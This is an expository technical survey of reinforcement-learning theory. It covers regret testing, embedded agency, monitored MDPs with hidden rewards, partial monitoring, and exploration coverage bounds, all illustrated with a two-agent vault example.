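#### Learning from payoffs alone

*Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) goes further. Its player isn't given the payoff function, can't observe the opponent, and doesn't need to know that it has one. The paper describes the player's strategy as a hat full of tickets, each naming an action. Each period, the player draws a ticket, takes that action and puts the ticket back. Occasionally a telephone call distracts the player, and during the call it picks an action uniformly at random.

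At the end of a "day" of many periods, the player compares its average payoff while off the phone with its average payoff from each action while on the phone. If some action did better by more than a fixed tolerance, the player picks a new hat at random, and every possible hat has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

Foster and Young prove that the procedure leads to near-equilibrium play in every finite two-player game if both players follow it. For any ε > 0, if the tolerances and the rate of calls are small enough, the hats large enough and the days long enough, play at any sufficiently late time is an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. The players find a near-equilibrium by random search and then tend to stay there, because neither sees a reason to change. They don't know that they have found one and may leave it, but on average they take much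 less time to get close than they then spend there.

This avoids the impossibility results for two reasons. The player's current hat depends on past random choices, so recent play alone doesn't determine what the player will do next, and the guarantee is weaker than permanent convergence. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of days, so it isn't a sample complexity bound, and it covers repeated games without changing states. Germano and Lugosi modified the procedure for games with more than two players and describe their version as working in general finite games. Foster and Young credit that version only with "generic" games, which exclude certain exceptional payoffs, and considered the question open for other games.

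A still explores when it is on the telephone. Suppose A's hat contains only Wait tickets, B always pushes and the world is good. If A is on the phone in 4% of rounds and pushes in half of those, it pushes about 185 times in a day of about 9,250 rounds. The average payoff from these pushes is about 0.8, well above the 0.4 for waiting, so A changes the tickets in its hat. To do this, A needs to know its own actions and payoffs, but not why pushing has a higher payoff.

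### Knowing one's own future policy

D'Andrea and Light note that standard reinforcement learners revise their policies after seeing new data, so they don't know at the start which policies they will use later. An agent may know its learning rule perfectly, but what it does in round 1,000 depends on rewards it hasn't received yet.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, describes a more basic obstacle. In the usual models, an agent is like a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controller. A robot is inside its environment, so a complete model of that environment would have to include a complete model of the robot, which would have to be as big as the robot itself. For example, if a robot has 1,000 bits of memory, recording the exact state of that memory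 takes all 1,000 bits and leaves none for the vault, for B or for any calculation.

This argument rules out a fully detailed self-model, but not every accurate self-description. A program can contain its own source code, and Demski and Garrabrant use such a program in one of their examples. They also accept that an agent smaller than the world might know the correct physical laws and starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. So an agent could know exactly how it makes decisions and still not know what it will decide. If it tried to find out by simulating itself in full, the simulation would have to include the agent running that same simulation.

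An agent that does know its next action has another problem, because its expected reward given any other action is undefined. If A is certain that it will wait, the probability that it pushes is zero, and its expected reward given that it pushes is 0/0. If A occasionally acts at random, every action has a positive probability and A can learn what each one leads to. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore, since it might otherwise treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. An agent that explores fully in this way therefore can't know all its future actions, but it can still know its policy in the sense used so far. For example, A can know that it pushes with probability 0.01 without knowing in which rounds.

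Random actions can also mislead a learner when other agents predict its behavior. Suppose B pushes only if it expects A to push. If A nearly always waits, B will wait too, even on the rare occasions when A pushes, and A will conclude that pushing earns nothing. But in the good world, A would earn 0.8 with a settled policy of pushing.

The self-model problem affects theorems that require the true world, including the agent itself, to be among the possibilities the agent considers. The best-known case is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment. Demski and Garrabrant note that existing proofs of AIXI's optimality assume the true environment is one of these. But AIXI is not computable, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, an environment that contains another AIXI is not in the set.

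Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that tries to predict its own actions together with its observations. They prove that for some sequences of actions, it never becomes permanently confident of the very simple rule that each observation repeats the action just taken. An adversary picks these actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. If the agent's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it does learn deterministic environments. Other Bayesian agents that predict themselves avoid the difficulty, but the best-developed ones need unlimited computing power.

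The counting proofs are unaffected because they leave the agent out of the environment. For a game with twelve state-action pairs and three states, the learner's model is a table of 36 transition probabilities that doesn't include the learner itself. Q-learning doesn't require the agent to know what it will do next, since its update uses the highest estimated value in the next state whatever the agent then does. The learner of Ceren and colleagues and the regret tester have to keep a policy unchanged while they test it, but they don't have to know which policy they will use afterward.

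These proofs assume that the agent affects the environment only through its actions, but a robot's calculations may also drain its battery. The theorem still applies if the state includes the battery charge and the transition probabilities account for the drain. If the drain depends on what the robot is calculating, the state must also include part of the robot's internal computation.

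## When an agent cannot see its own rewards

All the proofs so far fail if an agent neither knows its reward function nor ever observes a reward. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, mention several ways this happens. The person who judges a robot's work may have gone home, a sensor may have failed, or engineers may have been able to measure the reward only during training. An auction bidder is in a similar position if it never finds out what its purchases were worth.

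### Two worlds with the same history

Suppose the vault pays into an account that A cannot read, and B always pushes. A still sees the door open whenever it pushes. The account gains 0.8 per visit on average in the good world and 0.1 in the bad one, but nothing A observes depends on which world it is in. Every possible history therefore has the same probability in both worlds, whatever rule A follows.

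This rules out a PAC guarantee. Let x be the probability with which A's final policy pushes. The policy loses 0.4 × (1 − x) a round in the good world and 0.3 × x in the bad one. With ε = 0.1, A succeeds in the good world only if x is at least 0.75, and in the bad world only if x is at most 1/3. A's learning may involve chance, so x can vary between runs, but it has the same distribution in both worlds. No x meets both conditions, so the two probabilities of success add up to at most 1. In at least one world, A therefore fails with probability at least 1/2, however many rounds it plays.

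The same holds for any ε below 12/70, or about 0.171, because no x then satisfies both requirements. Not seeing the account matters only if B pushes in more than half of the rounds, because otherwise waiting is best in both worlds.

Knowing the reward function doesn't necessarily help an agent that can't observe its rewards. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with three states, which the agent knows are worth 0, 1/2 and 1. The agent starts in the middle state. One of its two actions always leads to the best state and the other to the worst, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and it receives the same blank observation whatever it does. It can switch actions at any time, so no mistake is permanent, but it still can't learn which action is better.

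Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's history gives the agent a reward it can calculate and leaves every policy's expected total reward unchanged, but it changes the standard for judging the agent. Learning theorists often measure "regret", the shortfall compared with someone who knew the true environment from the start. In Kosoy's example, if both possibilities are equally likely, the substitute reward is always 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy then earns 5 in total and appears to have no regret. Someone who knew which action was better would earn 9.5, so the true regret is 4.5.

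### Choosing without evidence

A still has to act. If it knows that only the two worlds are possible and that B always pushes, it can compare its options as follows.

| A's policy | Lowest average reward | Loss in the good world | Loss in the bad world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Push | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Push with probability 4/7 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The maximin rule chooses the policy whose lowest average reward is highest, so A waits. The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest loss is smallest. If A must always take the same action, it pushes under this rule, because its largest loss is 0.3 from pushing and 0.4 from waiting. A can do better by randomising, pushing with probability x. Its largest loss is smallest when the losses in the two worlds are equal, so 0.4 × (1 − x) = 0.3 × x, which gives x = 4/7. A then loses an average of about 0.17 a round in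 either world.

Both rules have odd consequences. Maximin would make A wait even if the vault yielded a reward of a million in the good world, because the choice depends only on rewards in the bad one. Under minimax regret, A's choice can change when it gains an option it doesn't use. Suppose A could also take a bet that yields 0.9 in the bad world and nothing in the good one. Among single actions, the largest possible loss is then 0.5 for waiting and 0.8 for pushing or betting, so A waits, although it would have pushed without the bet.

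If A can assign a probability to the good world, it can maximise its expected reward by pushing if that probability is above 3/7. A's observations never change the probability, so the decision depends entirely on A's prior belief.

### Monitored Markov decision processes

In many tasks an agent can see its reward only some of the time, and can influence when. A robot might ask its supervisor for a score, or carry a part to a room with measuring equipment. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model for such tasks with a single agent that sees the state.

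The model divides the agent's surroundings into an environment and a monitor. The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process that produces the task reward, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, so the agent may have to switch it on and may receive a negative monitor reward for using it. At each step, the agent chooses an environment action and a monitor action together, then sees either the true environment reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved". The usual assumption is that the monitor is truthful, which means it may hide a reward but never alters one.

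The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of all environment and monitor rewards, including those it doesn't see. If a robot's supervisor leaves the room, the robot's task stays the same, because the supervisor would have given the same scores had they stayed.

The vault becomes a task of this kind if A can pay 0.1 for a receipt that shows what it earned on a visit. By Hoeffding's inequality, sixteen receipts are enough to estimate A's average reward inside to within 0.35 with 95% confidence, which is enough to tell 0.8 from 0.1. The receipts cost 1.6, and in the bad world A also loses 0.3 on each of the sixteen pushes, so it loses 6.4 in total. An A that never buys receipts and pushes with probability 4/7 loses more than that within 38 rounds, and keeps losing.

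#### Why optimism fails

R-MAX and other algorithms that are optimistic about unfamiliar actions would never buy a receipt. If A assumes that a visit to the vault is worth 1, a visit with a receipt is worth only 0.9, so A always pushes without one. It never sees a reward that could correct its assumption, and in the bad world it loses 0.3 a round forever.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the same failure with a corridor. A small coin lies at the left end and a large one at the right end, and the agent starts near the small coin. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which incurs a penalty. The best policy is to ignore the button and walk to the large coin, but the agent has to press the button at least once to learn this. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable, so it always takes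 the nearer one and never presses the button. More frequent rewards elsewhere don't help. Even if every empty cell carries a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin, the agent still prefers the small one, because collecting it ends the penalties sooner.

Another popular method, posterior sampling, draws a possible environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs and acts as though it were the true one. In the vault, buying a receipt isn't the best action in either world, so this method never buys one. If A starts out thinking the two worlds are equally likely, it will push half the time forever. Methods that explicitly assign a value to information can avoid this problem, but Parisi and colleagues note that the calculations are often impractical even for small tasks.

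Their own algorithm makes exploration independent of estimated rewards. At each step t it finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, say N times, and calculates

β = log t / N

If β exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent heads for that combination by a route it has learned is quick. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The combinations include the monitor's states and actions, so the agent will eventually press the button even if doing so looks unpromising. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, the agent explores at step 1,000 if it has tried any combination fewer than about 7 times, and at step 1,000,000 if it has tried any fewer than about 14 times. The logarithm grows so slowly that the agent spends less and less of its time exploring.

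Kazemipour and colleagues report that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy if, for every environment state and action, there is some monitor state and action in which the agent will keep seeing the reward as long as it keeps exploring. This extends full coverage to the monitor, since the agent must try every action in every environment state under conditions that let it see the reward. The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

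#### Rewards that stay hidden

Kazemipour and colleagues consider that condition too strict for real tasks, because measuring equipment may cover only part of a building and supervisors may never work in the evening. They call a task "unsolvable" if any environment reward is never observable.

For such tasks they aim for the minimax-optimal policy. Among all the tasks that the agent could never tell apart from the true one, this is the best policy for the task in which every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. In their illustration, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest, but it can never observe what it gets by going left. The minimax-optimal policy is to take the gold, even if the treasure chest is on the left.

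Despite its name, this policy follows the maximin rule rather than the minimax regret rule. In the vault without receipts, A waits under this policy and gives up 0.4 a round in the good world. Waiting may be sensible where the worst outcome is a broken robot, but it loses a lot of reward where hidden rewards are usually good, and no later experience will correct the policy.

A learning algorithm cannot distinguish in advance between rewards that are permanently hidden and those that are merely hard to see. If it is optimistic about unseen rewards, it will keep trying to observe the permanently hidden ones forever, but if it is pessimistic, it will avoid places where it could have seen a good reward after a few more attempts. Monitored MBIE-EB, the algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues, deals with this by alternating between "optimise" and "observe" episodes.

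In an optimise episode, the agent assumes that any environment reward it has never seen is as low as possible. For everything else, it uses its current estimates and adds bonuses that shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of relevant observations. An attempt that produced only ⊥ doesn't count as an observation of the environment reward.

In an observe episode, the agent ignores the task and looks for rewards it hasn't seen before. It gives each state and action with an unseen reward a score, which is an upper limit on the probability that the next attempt will reveal the reward. After n failed attempts that limit is

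1 − e^(−c/n)

for a constant c. With c = 3, the limit is about 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100. The formula gives the largest probability of success for which n failures in a row would still have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%. The agent therefore tries hard at first and gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear.

#### The theorem and the experiments

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first sample complexity bound for tasks of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value in all but at most about

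(number of states) × (number of actions) × H / ( ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ )

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Both values refer to the task with the worst possible hidden rewards. The states and actions include those of the monitor, H is the maximum length of an episode, γ is the discount factor, and ρ is the smallest probability, other than zero, that the agent will see an environment reward when it acts.

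The factor 1/ρ plays the same role as a reachability constant. If one in twenty receipts is legible, A needs about 320 visits to read sixteen receipts. Kazemipour and colleagues prove a lower bound for a simpler problem without states, which shows that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. Rewards with ρ = 0 don't make the bound infinite, because the algorithm only has to treat them pessimistically.

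The bound is polynomial but very large. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.05, the part that doesn't depend on the size of the task is 2 billion. Kazemipour and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't suggest practical settings. In their experiments, they increased the bonuses slowly over time and tuned the constants by hand for each environment, so they tested a close variant of the algorithm in the theorem.

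The main test used a small grid called Bottleneck. A treasure chest gives a reward of 1, some gold bars give 0.1 and a snake gives −10. Several other cells give −10, but the agent can never see those rewards. A button switches the monitor on and off, and each step with the monitor on carries a penalty of 0.2. The minimax-optimal policy takes the shortest path that reaches the chest while avoiding the snake and the cells with hidden rewards, and switches the monitor off if it was on at the start.

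In results averaged over 30 runs, Monitored MBIE-EB found this policy both when the monitor always worked and when it revealed a reward only 5% of the time, though learning took much longer in the second case. An agent that knew beforehand how the unreliable monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps on average. The 2024 algorithm kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards. On 48 further benchmarks from the 2024 paper, Monitored MBIE-EB did clearly better than the 2024 algorithm on 43 and about equally well on the other 5.

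The Bottleneck result is weaker evidence for pessimism than it looks, because the hidden rewards there had the lowest possible value, so assuming the worst was correct. The older algorithm started from random guesses about rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it also converges to the minimax-optimal policy if its initial guesses are pessimistic, so its failure was partly due to those guesses. The new algorithm's advantage across the other benchmarks is better evidence that it explores efficiently, though it depends on counting visits and so works only for tasks with a manageable number of states.

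### Partial monitoring

An older theory, called partial monitoring, describes precisely how much worse a learner does when its rewards are hidden, in problems with no states to track. In each round the learner chooses an action and the environment chooses an outcome. A loss matrix gives the learner's loss for each combination, and a feedback matrix gives the signal it sees. The learner knows both matrices but gets information about the outcome and the loss only through the signal.

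In the vault example, the outcome is whether a visit would give a reward of 1 ("full") or 0 ("empty"), and the loss is 1 minus the reward. If B always pushes and A can buy receipts, the two matrices are as follows.

| A's action | Loss if full | Loss if empty | Signal if full | Signal if empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | blank | blank |
| Push | 0 | 1 | blank | blank |
| Push and buy a receipt | 0.1 | 1.1 | "1" | "0" |

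Let p be the proportion of rounds in which the vault is full. Waiting loses 0.6 on average and pushing loses 1 − p, so pushing is better if p is above 0.4 and waiting is better if it is below. Buying a receipt is never the best action, but it may still be worth doing for the information.

Waiting and pushing are "neighbours", meaning that a small change in p can switch the best action from one to the other. To choose between neighbours, A has to estimate the difference between their average losses, which is 0.4 − p here. A game is locally observable if, for every pair of neighbours, the learner can estimate this difference from the signals of those two actions and any others that are equally good at the point where the best action switches. It is globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference for every pair from the signals of all its actions.

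One can check this with linear algebra. The difference in loss between pushing and waiting is −0.6 if the vault is full and 0.4 if it is empty, which gives the vector (−0.6, 0.4). Each signal also corresponds to a vector with a 1 for every outcome that produces it. The blank signal gives (1, 1), and no multiple of this equals (−0.6, 0.4). The two receipts give (1, 0) and (0, 1), and

−0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (−0.6, 0.4)

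The vault with receipts is therefore globally but not locally observable.

Bartók, Foster, Pál, Rakhlin and Szepesvári (2014) proved in *Partial Monitoring* that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes falls into one of four classes. The class determines how regret grows over T rounds when the learner plays as well as possible against the worst sequence of outcomes. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. Small changes to the vault produce all four classes. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors.

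| Version of the vault | Class | Growth of regret | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting pays 1, as much as a full vault | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Each visit displays its reward | Easy (locally observable) | √T | 1,000 |
| A can buy receipts | Hard (only globally observable) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| A never learns what a visit paid | Hopeless (not globally observable) | T | 1,000,000 |

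The exponent 2/3 comes from having to pay for information. Suppose A buys receipts for n rounds. The cost is proportional to n, and the error in A's estimate of p is about 1/√n. If the true p is close to 0.4, A may then choose the wrong action and lose about 1/√n in each of the T rounds. The total, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3). If A sees its reward on each visit, it learns about the vault while using it and doesn't need a separate period of buying receipts.

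Sixteen receipts were enough in the earlier example because A knew the average reward was either 0.8 or 0.1. The classification covers every possible p, including values so close to 0.4 that A needs many more receipts to tell which action is better.

The easy class doesn't require the learner to see its rewards. If a bell rings whenever the vault is full, A doesn't need the receipts, even if it still can't read its account. The difficulty depends mainly on whether A's ordinary actions produce signals that reveal which action is better.

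### Rewards that an experiment can reveal

In an environment with states, the agent may need a series of actions to find out what reward it received. Kosoy proposes allowing rewards that the agent doesn't perceive but could estimate by a suitable experiment. A donor who pays for malaria prevention in another country usually never sees the person she saves, but she could in principle go and check. By contrast, no experiment could tell her about a being whose condition makes no difference to anything she could observe.

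Kosoy defines an "instrumental state" as a complete specification of the probabilities of all future observations under every policy the agent might follow. Two conditions of the world that give the same probabilities under every policy are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. In the vault without receipts, "A's account has just gained 1" and "A's account has just gained 0" are the same instrumental state, so the original rewards are not allowed. If a bank would later tell A its balance, the two states would be different and the rewards would be acceptable.

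Rewards must also respect probabilities. If θ and θ′ are instrumental states, then

R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = p · R(θ) + (1 − p) · R(θ′)

The agent can't distinguish the mixture on the left from a lottery that puts it in θ with probability p and in θ′ otherwise, so the two should be worth the same. Kosoy also requires R to be continuous, and proves that these conditions hold exactly when a suitable experiment exists. The experiment consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually and a rule for scoring what the agent observed, and its average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment *began*. A single run can be quite inaccurate, since the scores in the proof may range from −2 to 2 for rewards between 0 and 1.

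An agent may spoil a reward by observing it. Kosoy imagines a machine that pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look at the metal, but the manipulators inside then move chaotically and ruin the shape. The machine has to look occasionally to learn which levers work, then keep the shutter closed most of the time so the paperclips survive. A monitor that subtracts a fixed penalty for each reward it reveals can't represent this, because here the loss depends on what is in the box.

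Kosoy proves a regret bound for the simpler case in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know what it is worth. One example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by looking, but it doesn't know which is heavier until it has weighed some. Write N = 1 / (1 − γ) for the effective number of steps over which the agent cares about its reward. As N grows, the average regret per step is at most a constant times

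∛( (τ + t) · (D₁ + 1) · (D₂ + 1) · ln N / N )

Here t is the longest time the experiment is expected to take, τ measures how much the agent's starting point matters in the long run, and D₁ and D₂ measure the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. The average is over the agent's prior beliefs about its environment.

Kosoy's corresponding bound for visible rewards has a square root instead of a cube root. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the regret bound takes eight times as many steps when rewards are hidden, compared with four times as many when they are visible. With hidden rewards, the total regret over N steps grows roughly as N^(2/3), the same power as in the hard class of partial monitoring problems, where the learner also has to give up reward to find out what its actions are worth. The formula applies only to very large N. For smaller N, another term in the proof, which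 depends on how complicated the environment's transitions are, may matter more.

The bound also assumes that the agent can't do anything irreversible, including getting itself destroyed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking the bullets with its body. A destroyed robot makes no further observations, so instrumental rewards can't depend on whether the person survived. One could allow completely unobservable rewards and have the robot maximise its expected reward under its prior. This handles the bodyguard case easily but gives up any guarantee that the robot learns.

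### Why finding an equilibrium is a hidden-reward problem

When the goal is to find an equilibrium, letting every agent see its own rewards does not remove the difficulty that hidden rewards create. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding an equilibrium in an unknown game with visible rewards takes, in a precise sense, the same number of rounds as a single agent needs to find a good decision when its reward is hidden.

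In the multi-agent problem, one central algorithm chooses a policy for every agent in each round and sees all the rewards. After T rounds it must output an approximate equilibrium. In the hidden-reward problem, a single learner makes a decision in each round, receives an observation but does not see its reward, and must output a good decision at the end. In both problems the learner starts with a list of possible models, one of which is true. In the hidden-reward problem it also knows what each decision would be worth under each model, just as A knows how much reward the vault gives in the good world and in the bad one.

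It is easy to turn the multi-agent problem into a hidden-reward problem by treating the central algorithm as a single agent whose reward is higher the less the players would gain, in total, by deviating. Playing a joint policy doesn't reveal this reward, because the reward depends on what the players would have earned from actions they didn't take. In the original vault, where A can see what it earns, suppose the algorithm makes A wait and B push. A earns 0.4 in both worlds. It would gain another 0.4 by pushing in the good world and nothing in the bad world, so the same observations fit both a poor joint policy and an equilibrium. The algorithm has to make A push in other rounds to find out which it is. This reduction is exact, and the smallest possible error after T rounds is the same in both problems.

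The reduction in the other direction is more surprising because it has to turn a problem with hidden rewards into one with visible rewards. Foster and colleagues construct a two-player zero-sum game in which the first player plays the role of the original learner. They design the second player's actions so that good decisions in the original problem correspond to near-equilibria of the game, and vice versa.

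The rewards in this game are visible, but nearly all of them are zero, and there are so many possibilities that the algorithm is very unlikely to find a non-zero reward in the time available. If only one combination in a trillion opens a safe, a thousand guesses have a one in a billion chance of finding it, so it hardly matters that a correct guess would be easy to recognise. The reduction changes the smallest possible error by at most a constant times (T · ln T / W)^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds and W measures the size of the game. For 1,000 rounds and W equal to a trillion, this expression is about 0.009. A larger W makes it smaller, and the logarithm of the number of possible models grows only by ln W.

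Foster and colleagues use the equivalence to study how many rounds these problems need, mainly using the "decision-estimation coefficient". For a given margin, it measures how large a loss the learner can be forced to accept in the worst of the models that its exploration can't distinguish to within that margin. In the vault with an unreadable account, A can't distinguish the good world from the bad one at all. So however small the margin, the coefficient is 12/70 (about 0.171), which is the loss from pushing with probability 4/7. If A could see its rewards, it could distinguish the two worlds by pushing, and the coefficient would be zero for small enough margins.

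For a single agent that sees its rewards, this coefficient determines the required number of rounds up to logarithmic factors, provided the list of possible models isn't too long. With hidden rewards or several agents, it determines that number less precisely. Foster and colleagues construct two classes of games with the same expected rewards and the same statistical distances between models. Finding an approximate equilibrium takes about 1/ε rounds in one class and about 1/ε² in the other. With ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 rounds versus 10,000. Any measure of difficulty that uses only those rewards and distances gives both classes the same value.

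The equivalence is between whole classes of problems, and the games in the harder reduction are artificially large, so an ordinary game with visible rewards need not be as hard as the vault with an unreadable account. In the original vault, a central learner can find out what it needs by making both agents push a few times.

The result also measures only the quality of the final policy, not the reward lost during learning, although Foster and colleagues expect many of their results to extend to regret. Finally, it assumes that a single algorithm controls all the agents. Agents that learn separately can't do better than such an algorithm, so the lower bounds apply to them too. Separate learners may need many more rounds, but Foster and colleagues leave open how many.

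## Which states an agent has to visit

An agent that sees its rewards still has to reach the states where it can earn them. The counting proofs require enough visits to every state-action pair, but whether an agent can make those visits depends on how the states connect. Papers' assumptions about these connections vary widely in strength.

### Five grades of coverage

From the strongest to the weakest, the usual conditions are:

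- **Ergodic:** the agent keeps visiting every state, whatever policy it follows.
- **Communicating:** from every state, some policy leads to every other state.
- **Weakly communicating:** within one group of states, some policy leads from each state to every other. The agent sooner or later leaves all remaining states for good, whatever it does.
- **Positive reachability constant:** there is a number p > 0 such that, for every state, some policy visits it with probability at least p in an episode. A stricter version asks the same for every state-action pair.
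- **Coverage of good policies:** the agent's experience includes enough visits to whatever a good policy visits. It may lack everything else.

A robot that starts each episode in room 1 of a three-room building shows the differences.

| How the rooms connect | Strongest condition that holds | Why the next stronger one fails |
|---|---|---|
| A conveyor belt carries the robot from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, whatever it does | Ergodic | |
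| The robot can ride the belt or stay where it is | Communicating | A robot that always stays never leaves room 1 |
| The robot has to leave room 1 at once. It can move between 2 and 3 but can't return to 1 | Weakly communicating | No policy leads back to room 1 |
| The robot has to choose room 2 or room 3 and can't leave the room it chose | Positive reachability constant | No policy leads from room 2 to room 3 or back |
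| The robot can move between 1 and 2, but room 3 is sealed | Coverage of good policies | No policy reaches room 3 |

Even in the ergodic building, the robot may not achieve full coverage, because it may see every room and still never try some of its actions there. In the fourth building, the robot's first choice would be permanent if it didn't start again in room 1 after each episode. Permanent choices are a problem that needs separate treatment.

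The order isn't perfect. Suppose room 3 in the last building still had no entrance but had an exit that the robot had to take. The building would then be weakly communicating, but a robot that starts in room 1 would never reach room 3. Episodes can also be too short for the robot to act in every room. In the second building, which is communicating, a robot that acts only twice per episode never acts in room 3.

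The last condition matters most to an agent that learns from old records and can't collect new ones. The "concentrability coefficient" measures how well the records cover the policy it hopes to match. In a common form, it is the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of

(how often the policy visits the pair) / (how often the records contain it)

If a good policy enters room 2 in every episode but only one recorded episode out of fifty does, the coefficient is at least 50. Steier notes that a large coefficient increases the amount of data needed, however simple the environment is. If the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

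### Unreachable and rarely reached states

Errors about a state that no policy can reach don't lower the value of the learned policy. The simulation lemma weights each error in the learner's transition estimates by the probability that the policy reaches the state in the true environment, and that probability is zero here. If the learner estimates transitions from recorded frequencies, its model also contains no route into the state, so wrong reward estimates there can't affect how it acts in the states it can reach.

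Leaving hard-to-reach states unexplored can do some harm, but only a limited amount. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) call a state "significant" at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least η. In their example, one action gives the agent a one-in-a-million chance of entering a state, and no policy does better. If η is one in 100,000, that state is insignificant.

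The simulation lemma shows how large η can be. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1. If the learner is completely wrong about where an action leads, its estimate of the remaining reward is off by at most H. Any policy visits an insignificant state at a given step with probability below η, and there are at most S such states, so together they distort the policy's value by at most S × H × η at that step. Over H steps the distortion is at most

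S · H² · η

For this to stay within ε, it is enough that

η = ε / (S · H²)

With 100 states, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, η is 0.1 / 40,000, or 2.5 in a million. Jin and colleagues use half of this, 1.25 in a million, which leaves the other half of ε for errors about the significant states.

Ignoring such states saves a lot of exploration. An agent whose best policy reaches a state 2.5 times in a million episodes would need about 74 million episodes to collect 185 visits. Being wrong about that state at that step lowers the agent's expected reward by at most 20 × 0.0000025 = 0.00005 per episode.

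The argument depends on the limit on rewards. If a single reward could be as large as 1,000, the threshold would fall to 2.5 in a billion. So an agent that might meet a very rare disaster could lose more by ignoring rare states.

### Exploring before the rewards are known

Jin and colleagues introduced significant states to study an agent that first explores without any rewards. It then receives a reward function and has to find a near-optimal policy from the data it has already collected. It must be able to do this for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary chooses them. This happens when engineers repeatedly adjust a reward function until a robot behaves as they want, since collecting new data after each adjustment would be wasteful.

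Their algorithm explores in two stages. In the first, it takes each state and step in turn and assigns a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 everywhere else. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to be in that state at that step. An existing learning algorithm called EULER searches for this policy and returns a collection of policies. When the agent reaches the target state, it picks an action at random so that it tries them all.

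In the second stage, the agent plays one of these policies at random in each episode and records what happens. Once it receives a reward function, it estimates the transition probabilities from the records and computes a policy with any standard method.

The first stage guarantees that, for every significant state and every action, no policy visits the pair more than

2 · S · A · H

times as often as the recorded data do. The factor 2 appears because the policies for each target reach it on average at least half as often as the best possible policy. The factor A comes from choosing among A actions at random, and S × H from sharing the episodes among that many targets. With 100 states, two actions and 20 steps, the limit is 8,000. So if some policy visits a pair in one episode out of ten, the data will contain it at least once in 80,000 episodes on average.

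The algorithm tries to reach every state, so it doesn't have to find out which ones are significant. That distinction is used only in the proof. Earlier methods with coverage guarantees, derived from work on environments with very large state spaces, required every state to be reachable with substantial probability. Jin and colleagues don't need this assumption.

Their upper bound on the number of episodes is a constant times

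S²AH⁵ / ε² + S⁴AH⁷ / ε

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least about S²AH² / ε² episodes in the worst case. The table gives the values for 100 states, two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, without constants or logarithms.

| Part of the result | Formula | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | S²AH² / ε² | 800 million |
| Upper bound, first term | S²AH⁵ / ε² | 6.4 trillion |
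| Upper bound, second term | S⁴AH⁷ / ε | 2.6 quintillion |

Jin and colleagues describe their algorithm as near-optimal because the first term of its bound matches the lower bound in S, A and ε. This describes the whole bound only as ε goes to zero. The second term, which comes from the search in the first stage, is larger until ε falls below about 1 / (S²H²), or one in four million in this example. At ordinary accuracies, the algorithm's bound is therefore very far from the lower bound, though the algorithm may do better in practice than its bound suggests.

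For a reward function fixed in advance, they give the required number as about SAH² / ε², which is 8 million here. Being ready for every reward function therefore multiplies the required number by about S. In the construction behind the lower bound, an action leads to one of many states with almost equal probabilities. An agent with one reward function only has to estimate the average reward that follows the action, but an agent that must be ready for every reward function has to learn the probabilities themselves, which takes more samples when there are more possible next states.

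This lower bound doesn't settle whether an agent could avoid the extra factor if it has a single, fixed reward function that it can't see until later, and Jin and colleagues leave that question open. Their algorithm still works if the agent can see rewards while it explores, because visiting every significant pair often enough also gives it enough data to estimate the rewards.

### Learning only what lies within reach

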